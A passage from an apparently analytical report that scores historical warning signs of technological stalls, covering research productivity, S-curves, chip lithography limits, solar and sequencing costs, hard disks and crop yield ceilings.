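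Cutting a research budget slows growth much faster than freezing it does. If λ is 1, cutting research effort by three quarters immediately reduces growth to a quarter of its previous rate. The rise in the aircraft speed record probably ended more like this, since air forces stopped paying for faster aircraft while the record was still rising quickly.

Aircraft also illustrate a weakness of the formula, which sets no upper limit on growth. Bloom and colleagues say aircraft speed might improve slowly but could still grow exponentially if research did. However, no amount of research removes the steep rise in drag near the speed of sound, and the formula cannot represent such a barrier. It shows that growth can continue endlessly even as research productivity falls, but not that any particular technology can improve endlessly.

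Knowledge can also lose its value. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) object that Bloom and colleagues compare each year's growth with the same year's research, although research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises growth over many years and depreciates. The delay matters little while research grows steadily, as drug research has, but depreciation matters more once research budgets are frozen. Pests evolve to overcome crops' resistance, so breeders need some research just to maintain yields. Under a frozen budget, maintenance would take a rising share until no money was left for improvement, and growth would stop.

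### How long can research keep growing?

The date of a stall depends mostly on the limit to research effort. In a second invented example, one worker in 10,000 does research on some technology, the number of these researchers grows by 7% a year, and the labour force grows by 1%. Researchers' share of the labour force then rises by 6% a year and reaches one in a hundred after 77 years. If the share can rise no further, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the labour force. The technology's growth rate then gradually falls towards a seventh of its old level, and drops below the stall threshold 69 years after the share stops rising.

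A rough estimate of the limit on the share of workers who can do research is good enough, because raising it from one in a hundred to two would let the share rise for only 12 more years. An observer can't infer this limit from research productivity figures and has to estimate it from budgets, profits or the number of qualified people.

Crawford makes a similar point about the whole economy. The number of researchers can grow faster than the population only while a rising share of people become researchers, so population growth eventually limits how fast that number can grow. World population growth has slowed for more than fifty years, but the number of researchers has kept rising.

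### Is exponential growth a fair standard?

In a comment on an early draft, the economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, questioned the use of percentages. He noted that chips had become millions of times denser since the early 1970s, and found it hardly surprising that doubling their density now took more researchers than doubling it then. The draft put the increase at about 25 times.

According to the published figures, the number of transistors per chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, a three-millionfold increase, while research effort rose 18-fold. Each effective researcher therefore added over 150,000 times as many transistors per chip in 2014 as in 1971, so the marginal return to chip research rose when measured in transistors rather than percentages.

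Crawford gives the example of a company whose five salespeople each sell $1 million a year. The next year it has ten, who also sell $1 million each, so total sales double. If sales double again with twenty salespeople, percentage growth per salesperson has halved, though each still sells $1 million. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that their title might more accurately have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

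DeLong's objection is convincing for chips but not for most of the other cases. With λ at 1, the absolute gain per researcher rises if φ is positive and falls if it is negative. For maize, soybeans, wheat and the American economy, the estimates of φ are well below zero, so absolute gains per researcher fell too. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon reach a finding in *Is Growth Additive?* that supports the same conclusion: American productivity has grown by a roughly constant amount each year since 1947. If research effort grew by about 4.3% a year, its average since the 1930s, the yearly gain per effective researcher halved every 16 years.

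An independent check also supports the chip data. AMD had improved its chips more per research dollar than Intel, which raised the suspicion that Intel's inefficiency was driving the result. To test this, an analysis on the blog Nintil counted only research spending by TSMC, which makes chips but doesn't design them, and by the companies that supply the industry's equipment. That spending still rose about 15-fold from 1995 to 2015, or 8-fold after adjusting for wages.

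Nintil compares this to the lowest estimate in the original paper, also 8-fold. But that estimate covers 43 years and Nintil's covers 20, so research effort grew roughly twice as fast in Nintil's data. Nintil concludes that no plausible selection of firms would make research productivity constant, and that it is probably wrong to assume it is constant. Perhaps steady progress has always required exponentially growing research. If so, falling research productivity is normal and doesn't signal trouble.

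Crawford agrees that ideas get harder to find but denies that this explains stagnation. If nothing else affected growth, it would have been fastest in prehistory, when all the easy discoveries remained. Instead, growth accelerated over thousands of years because more people with better tools were looking. The cause of a slowdown in the past fifty years must therefore be something that changed in that period. This argument is sound, though slower growth in research effort would be such a change.

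### Are ideas harder to find, or is growth?

An economy's productivity also depends on more than research. A reader of Crawford's essay cited Venezuela, where productivity fell because institutions decayed, not because the country forgot how to do things. Falling research productivity could therefore mean that researchers find fewer ideas, or that the economy makes less use of the ideas they find.

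Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations separately in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They used US patents to measure ideas and linked them to confidential census records of nearly all American private-sector employers from 1977 onwards. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. The ratio fell among listed companies, which may explain why earlier studies found a decline. Listed companies' share of patents also shrank, from 63% to 55%.

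They also estimated that a 10% increase in a firm's own R&D spending was associated with about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.7% more by the 2010s. After accounting for research spending, they found a clear long-run decline in patenting in only 2 of 18 tests.

Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also increased their sales per worker faster, and this link had not weakened in the later years either. Instead, the growth that patents did not explain was lower for firms in general after about 2002. Possible causes include regulation, weaker competition and fewer benefits from other firms' inventions. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas have become harder to sell.

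Fort and colleagues also criticise how Bloom and colleagues infer diminishing returns. The estimate of 1 − φ is whatever number reconciles growth with research effort, so it can fit any data, and it ranges from 0.2 to above 7. Anything else that slows growth, such as a new regulation, therefore makes ideas look harder to find.

This criticism is fair, but patents are an imperfect substitute. Firms keep many inventions secret, and patents vary greatly in value, although Fort and colleagues also found increases in citations and "breakthrough" patents per research dollar. More importantly, their results do not imply that constant research would sustain constant growth. If φ were 1, patents per research dollar should rise in proportion to the stock of ideas. Patents per dollar rose 1.5-fold while research spending nearly tripled, so total patents from these firms must have roughly quadrupled.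 If the stock of ideas grew by a similar factor, φ is well below 1, and growth would still depend on expanding research even though patents have become cheaper to produce.

The dispute matters for policy. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that a large supply of AI researchers would be the obvious remedy if Bloom and colleagues are right. More researchers would help much less if the obstacles lie between invention and use.

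### Research on AI itself

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that AI research probably gets harder too, but it is unclear whether this has begun to slow the field or whether automated research will raise its productivity first.

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) offers evidence that AI research repeatedly runs short of ideas and then recovers. Each major breakthrough, from the image-recognition network AlexNet to large language models, increased the number of ideas the field could support, but researchers used up those ideas faster than they had after the previous breakthrough. Research productivity measured late in such a cycle would look alarmingly low, even if a new breakthrough were about to raise it. The next breakthrough may also depend on ideas outside the current approach, so abandoning all alternatives could delay it.

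AI experiments need computing power, so a measure of research effort has to include compute as well as researchers. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) models research output with compute and labour as separate inputs, each with its own exponent. In this model, research effort can keep growing after hiring stops if compute grows, and it can slow despite rapid hiring if compute becomes scarce.

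The value of λ is also uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) conservatively estimates that 100 times the research effort in a year would make research about 30 times faster, which implies a λ of about 0.74. For AI researchers λ might be closer to 1, because additional copies would be as capable as the first, whereas additional human researchers tend to be less talented. But more thinking would become less useful if experiments could not keep pace.

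AI could also change the frozen-budget example, because a better AI system may do more research. Suppose that each 1% improvement in AI raises research effort by ε%. With human effort held constant, growth speeds up if λ × ε is greater than 1 − φ. If it is smaller, growth still fades, but more slowly than it would without AI research. With λ at 1, ε would need to exceed 0.2 for growth to speed up if returns are like those for chips, and about 3.4 if they are like those for the whole economy.

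*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the response of research effort to AI capability the hardest part of this feedback to measure. Existing studies mostly test whether researchers work faster with AI. The paper proposes randomised trials to measure how much additional research a given improvement in AI makes possible. Until such estimates exist, forecasters cannot use a fall in AI's research productivity to predict when a stall will come.

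### Scores

We calculated the dates below by assuming that research productivity fell at a steady rate and that the signal could be read once productivity had halved. We did not score American maize because its recent slowdown is too uncertain.

| Series | Research productivity | Signal readable | Stall | Score | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | Halved every 10 years | About 1981 | No | False alarm | – |
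| US productivity, from the 1930s | Halved every 13 years | 1940s | No, a slowdown | False alarm | – |
| US maize yields, from 1969 | Halved every 7 to 11 years | 1976 to 1980 | Uncertain since 2013 | Not scored | Unknown |

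## How often has a slowdown been followed by renewed acceleration?

Growth has picked up again after a slowdown in several well-documented technologies, sometimes to a faster pace than before. Usually a new method replaced one that was nearing its limits, as when jets replaced propeller airliners that had stopped getting faster. Some of the cases below are famous because they recovered, so they are better evidence of how recoveries happen than of how often they do.

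### How S-curves add up to a steady trend

Suppose that each method improves along an S-curve, that its ceiling is ten times the ceiling of the method before it, and that a new method arrives every nine years. The overall level is the sum of the curves:

y(t) = Σ Kᵢ / (1 + e^(−r(t − τᵢ)))

where Kᵢ is the ceiling of method i, τᵢ is the date at which it reaches half that ceiling, and r is its initial growth rate. In the long run y grows tenfold every nine years, which is one doubling every 2.7 years. With r at 0.8, however, the doubling time swings between about 1.7 years within a pulse and 6 years between pulses. Someone who fitted a single S-curve near the end of a pulse would be right that the current method was almost exhausted, but wrong about the trend.

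*The real cost of sequencing* describes long exponential trends such as Moore's law as several S-curves laid on top of one another. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) looked for the separate curves. They took the densest chip that Fairchild or Intel sold each year from 1959 to 2013 and found six pulses.

| Midpoint of pulse | Years from 10% to 90% of the pulse | Ceiling, transistors per mm² |
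|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 6.1 | 18 |
| 1972 | 5.5 | 350 |
| 1980 | 7.5 | 2,800 |
| 1991 | 5.3 | 31,000 |
| 1999 | 4.9 | 680,000 |
| 2008 | 9.5 | about 9 million |

(The published ceiling for the last pulse lies far outside its own error range, so the table uses the middle of that range.)

Density typically rose about tenfold in six years and then hardly grew for at least three. On the fitted dates, the longest gap between one pulse completing 90% of its growth and the next completing 10% was a little under five years, in the mid-1980s. None of the pauses lasted the seven years required to count as a stall in chip density, so a warning based on any of them would have been a false alarm.

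The method may exaggerate the pulses. The algorithm searched for spurts followed by flat years, and it fitted six curves, with 18 adjustable parameters, to at most 55 yearly data points. A record of one company's best product also goes flat whenever that company releases nothing new. Still, six pulses scored better than two on a statistical criterion that penalises complexity, and two scored better than an exponential with one change of slope.

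Burg and Ausubel expected "one or possibly two more pulses", though they call this speculative. One has probably since happened and ended. By 2020 Apple's first 5 nm phone chip was about 15 times as dense as the ceiling of the sixth pulse, although phone chips tend to be denser than desktop processors. Density has grown slowly since then, and this slow period is already longer than any earlier gap between pulses.

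### Solar panels and the silicon shortage

For decades the price of solar panels fell by about 20% each time cumulative production doubled. In 2004 Germany greatly increased its solar subsidies, and demand outran the supply of purified silicon. The Economist's *Silicon rally* (2008) reported that the price of silicon had risen from $25 a kilogram in 2003 to as much as $250, and that this had abruptly stopped the fall in panel prices.

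In *Accuracy of progress ratios determined from experience curves*, van Sark, Alsema and colleagues (2008) found that each doubling of production cut prices by 20.6% from 1976 to 2006, but by only 11.6% over the most recent ten years. After ten more doublings, the first rate would leave prices at 10% of their starting level and the second at 29%. But over the ten years starting in 1991, each doubling cut prices by an unusually large 29.6%. Ten years of price data were evidently not enough to establish either a slowdown or an acceleration.

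In *Interim monitoring of cost dynamics for publicly supported energy technologies* (2009), Gregory Nemet tested whether recent cost increases in the most heavily subsidised energy technologies deviated from the trend by more than forecasters should have expected. He compared wind and solar power with the range of earlier forecasts, using two measures of significance. On both, wind was within the range and solar was outside it. The warning for solar was therefore statistically significant, but it was still a false alarm. Such a test can show that a price has left its trend, but identifying the cause requires other evidence.

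The causes had little to do with the technology. In *Solar Photovoltaics*, Nemet (2012) attributes roughly half of the price increase to material costs and the rest mostly to subsidised buyers who were willing to pay more. Some of this was visible at the time. Elektor, an electronics magazine, quoted an industry insider who said that production costs were still falling by 7% to 10% a year even though prices were flat, and who expected a 20% price cut in 2009. The Economist expected silicon to get cheaper soon. Production of thin-film panels, a rival technology that needs less raw material, had grown by more than 90% a year on average, according to *PV Status Report 2009* (2009).

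Legal Planet's *Hip Hip Hoo—-Wait A Minute* (2009) saw little evidence that solar subsidies were producing economies of scale, and cited a 1980 US government target of $1 per installed watt by 1988. Its point about past optimism was fair, but prices were just starting to collapse. Panels that sold for around $4 a watt in 2008 cost less than $1 by 2012.

The financial crisis helped lower solar module prices. It cut demand more than production, which NREL, the American renewable energy laboratory, noted brought forward a glut that people in the industry already expected. Prices then fell faster than the old 20% rule implied, and *Cost- and Price Dynamics of Solar PV Modules* (Reichelstein and Sahoo, 2015) mentions analysts' doubts about whether costs had fallen as far as prices. Yet the low prices lasted. EIA, the US energy statistics agency, conceded that it had not anticipated the decline,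 and pv magazine's *US studies show 2050 cost forecasts for solar, wind and batteries* reports that about half of the cost projections for 2050 are already on a par with today's prices.

### DNA sequencing

The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked what its sequencing centres spend to produce one human genome. The figures below are rounded.

| Date | Cost per genome | Halving time since previous row |
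|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million | – |
| October 2004 | $18.5 million | 1.3 years |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | 2.2 years |
| October 2011 | $7,700 | 0.4 years |
| April 2015 | $4,200 | 4.0 years |
| October 2015 | $1,250 | 0.3 years |
| May 2022 | $525 | 5.3 years |

The cost of DNA sequencing fell 900-fold in the four years after late 2007. By then its halving time had lengthened by about two thirds, and an analyst could reasonably have concluded that the technology was maturing. The sequencing centres had been using refined versions of Sanger sequencing, a method from the 1970s, but from January 2008 their cost figures were based on machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel. These machines had been on sale since 2005, so anyone who followed the equipment market had two or three years' notice of the change, while the cost data still showed a slowdown.

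No such slowdown preceded the flat spell that began in 2011, as sequencing costs had fallen by nearly two thirds in the previous nine months. The next three and a half years were slow and long enough to count as a stall when compared with the whole decade from 2001, in which costs halved every nine months on average, but only as a slowdown when compared with the Sanger years alone. The fall in 2015 again came from new equipment, which Illumina had announced in January 2014 with the promise of a $1,000 genome. Costs have fallen slowly since then, so the 2015 fall may have interrupted a long stall rather than ended it.

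### Hard disks

Hard-disk density is the number of bits stored on each square inch of disk. The table gives rounded figures over time for some of the densest drives on sale.

| Year | Bits per square inch | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 2,000 | – |
| 1980 | 12 million | 1.9 years |
| 1991 | about 100 million | 3.6 years |
| 1997 | 2.7 billion | 1.3 years |
| 2002 | 70 billion | 1.1 years |
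| 2010 | 540 billion | 2.7 years |
| 2016 | 1.3 trillion | 4.7 years |
| 2024 | 1.7 trillion | about 20 years |

The doubling time for hard disk storage density nearly doubled in the 1980s, but the fastest growth in the industry's history followed. In 1991 IBM began to read disks with magnetoresistive heads, whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field. These heads could detect much smaller bits than the older ones, which relied on induced currents. A more sensitive version appeared in 1997.

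This boom gave rise to Kryder's law, named after the chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. Under the law, density doubles about every 13 months, or grows a thousandfold every 10.5 years. Growth had already slowed by the time the claim appeared in print in 2005. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) found that magnetic storage had taken 28 months to double over the whole period studied.

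After 2002 the doubling time lengthened again, and growth didn't recover. Bits had become so small that ordinary heat could flip them. The slowdown was clear by 2010, about six years before density at the frontier nearly stopped rising. In the large drives that data centres buy, density roughly doubled between 2016 and 2024, which is just short of a stall, so the classification is close. A disk engineer who learned in the 1980s to ignore lengthening doubling times would have been badly wrong in the 2010s.

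### Are S-curves any use for forecasting?

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, argued in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986) that managers should plot a technology's performance against the effort spent on it. When the resulting S-curve flattens and extra effort yields smaller gains, a company should move its money to the successor before a competitor does. This warning applies to a single method, so falling returns to Sanger sequencing would have been a good reason to stop investing in Sanger machines but weak evidence that genomes would stay expensive.

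Clayton Christensen studied disk drives in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992). Components did improve along S-curves, but the curves flattened at different levels in different companies. Some firms got far more performance from the old heads and disks than others that had abandoned them as mature. Christensen suggested that the forecast of a limit could itself cause the flattening, because a company that thinks a method is nearly exhausted moves its engineers elsewhere and progress stops. A limit is therefore hard to infer from the curve alone, since a slowdown caused by neglect looks the same as one caused by physics.

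In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis traced 14 technologies in four markets, including computer memory and printers, and found that most did not follow a single S-curve. Performance improved in irregular steps separated by long plateaus, which often ended in a large jump. A manager who mistook the first plateau for the top of the curve would have abandoned the technology too soon.

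The 2012 study by Sood and colleagues extended this work to 25 technologies. It withheld the last five years of each record and compared several models' predictions for those years. The table gives the median errors, on a logarithmic scale, for versions of the models that used only past performance.

| Forecast | Median error |
|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 0.45 |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 |
| No change at all | 0.24 |
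| Steps and waits (their own model) | 0.20 |

Assuming no improvement for five years thus beat both the exponential and the S-curve, but the technologies had not necessarily stalled. The median technology improves an estimated once every four and a half years, nearly the length of the test, so a forecast of no change is often right for most of a five-year window and wrong soon afterwards. The estimates also use only the best product on sale, which makes progress look more abrupt than it is in the laboratory.

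The average wait for further improvement ranged from a little over a year for magnetic storage to almost twenty years for incandescent lamps. Five years without improvement would therefore have been unremarkable for lamps but alarming for magnetic storage. A technology's own record of pauses is a better guide to how worrying a plateau is than any general rule.

### What separated pauses from lasting stalls

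Solar power is the easiest case to explain, and it was also the easiest to interpret at the time, because one input had become ten times more expensive, its price was public, and producers had a strong incentive to build more capacity. No comparable shortage explains the end of growth in airliner speed or processor clock speed.

A rival method is harder to judge. The new sequencing machines had been on the market for over two years before sequencing costs collapsed. IBM had used magnetoresistive heads in tape drives since the mid-1980s, before it put them in disks. Jet airliners had carried paying passengers since 1952, seven years before the 707's cruise speed ended the plateau in propeller airliner speeds. In all three cases, somebody was already selling the replacement, or something closely related to it, while progress with the older method was slowing.

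Methods that only worked in demonstrations have a much worse record. Seagate was promoting heat-assisted recording, which uses a laser to write smaller bits, in 2002. Large-capacity drives that use it didn't reach the market in volume until around 2024, too late to prevent the slowdown of the 2010s. New Dutch wheat varieties kept improving in official trials for two decades while farmers' yields stayed flat. Reaching the market isn't enough either. Concorde flew passengers for 27 years, but its price kept it marginal.

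The most useful sign that growth will resume is therefore a replacement that ordinary customers can already afford or soon will. In these cases, one was visible two to seven years beforehand. But this test comes from a handful of histories whose outcomes were already known, and it would not have helped in 2011, when sequencing costs stopped falling while the newest method was already in use.

### Scores

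For solar panels and sequencing, doubling time means the time it takes for a dollar to buy twice as much. Nemet reports that solar costs fell about a hundredfold over five decades, which gives the doubling time of 7.5 years cited earlier.

| Series | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time | Signal readable | Stall | Score | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel chip density, five pauses to about 2003 | about 2.4 years | Little growth for several years | During each pause | No | False alarms | – |
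| Solar panels, 2004–2008 | 7.5 years | No growth | 2008 at the latest | No | False alarm | – |
| DNA sequencing, 2004–2007 | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 2007 | No | False alarm | – |
| DNA sequencing, from 2011 | 0.7 years | 4.0 years | Not before 2011 | Yes, interrupted in 2015 | Miss | None |
| Hard-disk density, 1980–1991 | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | 1991 at the latest | No | False alarm | – |
| Hard-disk density, from 2016 | 2.0 years | about 20 years | 2010 | Yes, at the frontier | Hit | 6 years |

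## Does distance to a known ceiling warn better than slowing growth?

Distance to a ceiling can give warning while growth is still steady, but only if the ceiling is real. For airliner speed, a ceiling known from aerodynamics would have warned that growth would end, even though the speed figures gave no warning. In the late 1970s, chip engineers used equally sound physics to calculate a ceiling for printing circuits, but the industry later exceeded it.

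### Doublings left

If K is the ceiling and y the current level, the number of doublings left is log₂(K/y). A technology at an eighth of its ceiling has three doublings left. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the years left before the technology reaches its ceiling, if the doubling time stays constant.

In 1936 the new DC-3 airliner cruised at 180 mph, and airliner cruise speed had been doubling every 17 years. Suppose an observer took the speed of sound at cruising altitude, about 660 mph, as the ceiling, because drag rises steeply near it. That left log₂(660/180) = 1.9 doublings, which would take 32 years and put the end of growth in 1968. By 1946 airliners cruised at 310 mph, and the doubling time since 1926 was 14.6 years. The same calculation then gave 1.1 doublings, or 16 years, and put the end of growth in 1962, three years after the stall actually began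 in 1959.

This result depends on assuming steady percentage growth. Cruise speed had risen by an average of 9.5 mph a year since 1926, and at that constant gain it would not have reached 660 mph until 1983.

For a technology that improves quickly, even a rough estimate of the ceiling can give a usable date for the stall. An estimate of twice the true ceiling makes the predicted date one doubling time too late, which is about 15 years for airliners but only two or three for transistors.

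### Ceilings inferred from the curve

When no ceiling is known from theory, forecasters often fit an S-curve to the data and read the ceiling off it. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that this usually fails because early data contain a lot of information about the initial growth rate but very little about whatever will eventually slow growth.

They give the extreme case of a curve that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then starts to bend. Below that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so even infinitely many perfect measurements could not tell them apart. Fitting a logistic curve to such data would still produce an estimate of the ceiling, but the estimate would come from the choice of formula.

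When an S-curve is fitted to data from before the halfway point, the estimated ceiling tends to be about twice the current level, or one doubling away, whether the true number of doublings left is one or ten. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating such an estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth meets strong resistance early on.

Their examples include a forecast from July 2020 of 14.1 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. The true number was at least ten times as high a year later, an error of more than three doublings. They also cite M. King Hubbert, who predicted in 1956 that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. World production kept rising. American production did peak in 1970, but fracking took it past that peak in 2018, so even that forecast held only for older drilling methods.

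Knowing the initial growth rate in advance helps in estimating a ceiling, though the evidence for how much is thin. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, took five noisy measurements from before the halfway point, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the initial growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. The noise was larger than the true values at the first three points, so much of this accuracy probably came from the method's assumption that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

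The most detailed error estimates come from *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), in which Modis and Alain Debecker made some 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling is within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. An observer at the halfway point would then know that between 0.7 and 1.3 doublings remained. By that time growth has already fallen to half its initial rate, so the slowdown is visible without fitting a curve.

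The uncertainty grows quickly when less of the curve is available. In the same simulations, a growth rate 10% lower could go with a ceiling twice as high. Noise in an early record can easily obscure such a small difference in growth.

A later article, *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007), gives the confidence level for the same result as 95% and warns that all fitting programs are biased towards low ceilings. Modis tries several weightings of the data and keeps the highest ceiling. Even so, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years, within the expected error.

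Modis made a less accurate forecast in the same article, that Microsoft's cumulative revenue might be about halfway to its ceiling. Since 2007, the company has taken in several times as much as it had in its whole history until then. Modis had allowed for an exception if Microsoft became a different kind of company, and the growth of its cloud business might count as such a change. But an exception that broad would excuse almost any forecast that turned out too low.

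Researchers also fit a curve to infer irreducible loss, the part of a language model's prediction error that no amount of compute removes.

### Propellers and the presumptive anomaly

The best case for using ceilings comes from the historian Edward Constant, who studied the origins of the jet engine. He used the term "presumptive anomaly" for cases where a technology still works well and is still improving, but science implies that it will fail under future conditions or that a different system would do much better. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) summarises the main example, in which engineers used fundamental physics to predict the limits of the piston engines that drove propellers.

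The propeller's problem is easy to reproduce. Its tip moves in a circle and also forwards with the aircraft, so its speed through the air is

tip speed = √(rotational speed² + forward speed²)

Designers in the 1920s usually ran their propellers at rotational tip speeds of 600 to 800 feet per second. Sound travels at about 970 feet per second at cruising altitude. The tips therefore reach the speed of sound when the aircraft flies at between 370 and 520 mph, depending on the design. Beyond that, shock waves at the tips waste a growing share of the engine's power.

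In the mid-1930s, the performance of propeller aircraft did not show that they were approaching a speed limit. Airliners cruised at less than 200 mph, and the new variable-pitch propeller, whose blades turn to suit the speed of flight, was improving them. Yet the British engineer Frank Whittle was already designing a jet engine for an aircraft that would fly at 500 mph at 69,000 feet. An engineer who had waited for propeller speeds to level off would have started about ten years later.

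The limit has also proved fairly accurate. The Soviet Tu-114, the fastest propeller airliner, cruised at about 480 mph in the 1960s, within the calculated range.

But the propeller limit applied only to propellers, and airliners went on getting faster once they had jets. Someone using it to forecast airliner speed would have predicted only the pause between 1946 and 1951. Constant's case also benefits from hindsight, because jets succeeded and historians remember the people who foresaw the need for them. The chip industry had many people who predicted limits that never arrived, and they are less famous.

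### Lithography and the limit that moved

Chip makers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, called a resist, on a silicon wafer. This is optical lithography. The smallest feature that it can print follows from a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect, and k₁ depends on the resist and the rest of the process. In the late 1970s, production machines used a wavelength of 0.436 µm (thousandths of a millimetre), lenses with an NA of about 0.167 and a k₁ of about 1, which gave features of 2.6 µm. Experts doubted that the machines could use wavelengths much below 0.24 µm, which put the limit at 0.24 / 0.167 = 1.44 µm if NA and k₁ stayed the same.

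They had a good reason for not expecting larger lenses. A larger NA prints finer features, but it also reduces the depth of focus, the distance above and below the wafer within which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / NA²

Manufacturers wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature. Setting 0.5/NA² equal to 3/NA gives a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.167, the value already in use.

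Going from 2.6 to 1.44 µm would multiply density by 3.3, or 1.7 doublings. At Intel's pace at the time, 2.9 years per doubling, optical lithography had about five years left. Most experts reached a similar conclusion and expected X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths, to replace it within the decade. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

The table follows what happened to the limit, using Henderson's values for each term.

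| Change | Shortest wavelength, µm | NA | k₁ | Limit, µm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the late 1970s | 0.24 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| Larger lenses | 0.24 | 0.43 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Manufacturers accept a shallower focus | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Better resists and process control, in research | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

The estimated minimum feature size fell sixfold, although the wavelength used to calculate it stayed the same. Density varies with the inverse square of feature size, so the original estimate put the density limit 5.2 doublings too low, equivalent to 15 years of growth at the pace of the time.

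Each of the other terms had looked fixed for a different reason. The NA of 0.167 was close to the maximum for the curved mirrors in the machines of the 1970s, but machines with glass lenses came out in 1978, and Nikon and Canon then learned to make much larger lenses. The threefold depth of focus was a habit of the manufacturers, who learned to work with a ratio of one to one when they had a reason to. The value of k₁ reflected how well people could control resists and alignment, which improved.

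Henderson adds that if X-ray machines had taken over on schedule, historians could have attributed the change to the limit set by the wavelength of light, and nobody would have discovered that this limit was false.

By 1994 experts put the limit at about 0.2 µm and expected optical lithography to lose its place at the leading edge within three or four years, which also proved wrong. A later industry roadmap gave it until 0.13 µm, with a successor needed for 0.10 µm, but Resor writes that this roadmap also "didn't last long". According to SemiWiki, X-ray lithography was based on the false assumption that light could not print below 0.25 µm, and optical machines were still used for the generation of chips called 14 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet machines, which use a wavelength of 0.0135 µm, took over the finest layers around 2019, some forty years after the first predictions.

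The rivals failed despite having fine enough resolution. Fabian Pease recalls that electron beams drew lines narrower than 0.1 µm in 1960 and a feature of 0.01 µm three years later. But a beam that fine writes slowly, and X-ray machines needed a particle accelerator as their light source and fragile masks drawn at the same scale as the circuit. Pease thinks a new method has to be ten times better to displace an established one.

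### Yield gaps on farms

Farming offers a larger test because the same crops grow under thousands of different ceilings. The ceiling, or yield potential, is the yield a variety would reach if nothing limited its growth except sunlight, temperature, carbon dioxide and, on unirrigated land, rainfall. The yield gap is the difference between yield potential and what farmers harvest.

Average farm yields tend to level off at 75% to 85% of yield potential (K). Grassini and colleagues explain that closing the rest of the gap requires fine-tuning many aspects of management at once, and that the cost, labour and risk may exceed the value of the extra grain. The practical ceiling is therefore about 0.8K, which leaves yields about a third of a doubling less room to grow than a ceiling of K would.

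In *Global spatially explicit yield gap time trends reveal regions at risk*, Gerber, Ray and colleagues (2024) tested whether a closing gap between crop yields and their ceiling predicts stagnation. They collected yields of ten crops from about 20,000 districts and other political units. Their ceiling was the "attainable yield", the level exceeded by only the best 5% of the harvested area with similar climate, soil and irrigation. They compared districts where the gap had closed between 1986 and 2000 with the rest.

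Yields in the districts with closing gaps were more likely to stagnate between 2000 and 2012, by factors ranging from 1.8 for sugar cane to 3.75 for soybeans. The effect appeared in every crop except oil palm. It also held among districts whose yields had been growing fastest, so fast growth returning to normal doesn't fully explain it.

Gerber and colleagues found that the rate at which the gap between yields and their ceiling closed predicted stagnation better than either past yields or the size of the gap. This favours ceilings over slowing growth as a warning, although distance to the ceiling was the weaker of the two gap measures. A likely reason is that poor roads or expensive fertilizer keep some gaps the same size for decades, and a gap that isn't closing is little help in predicting when growth will end.

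These factors are less useful to a forecaster than they look. If the base rate of stagnation among soybean districts is 10%, a factor of 3.75 raises the risk to about 38%, so most warnings would still be false alarms. The definition of stagnation was also lenient. It included any district whose yields had clearly risen before 2000 and whose later growth was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A district with steady growth but erratic weather can meet that definition.

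The ceiling moves as well, because breeders and the best farmers keep raising it. If the ceiling grows at rate g_K and yields at rate g, the number of doublings left shrinks each year by

(g − g_K) / ln 2

If yields are half a doubling below a fixed ceiling and grow at 2% a year, they will reach it in 17 years. If the ceiling rises by 1.2% a year, as attainable rice yields did from 1975 to 2010, they will take 43 years.

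Gerber and colleagues extended the trends of 1998 to 2012 and predicted that rice would reach its attainable yield on 18% of its area by 2030. Measured by production, the share was 51% in Bangladesh and 34% in Vietnam. Maize would reach its attainable yield on only 3% of its area. They class 84% of the rice area, 56% of the wheat area and 25% of the maize area as under "ceiling pressure", meaning that the gap between actual and attainable yield is closing or the attainable yield has stopped rising.

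New varieties have raised Indian wheat yields almost a third above their supposed plateau, which is a reason for caution. Dutch wheat yields, by contrast, stalled while better varieties kept raising the ceiling. Gerber and colleagues call this pattern a "stalled floor" and find it on 16% of the world's wheat area. A signal based on closeness to the ceiling would miss this kind of stall.

### Energy limits of silicon chips

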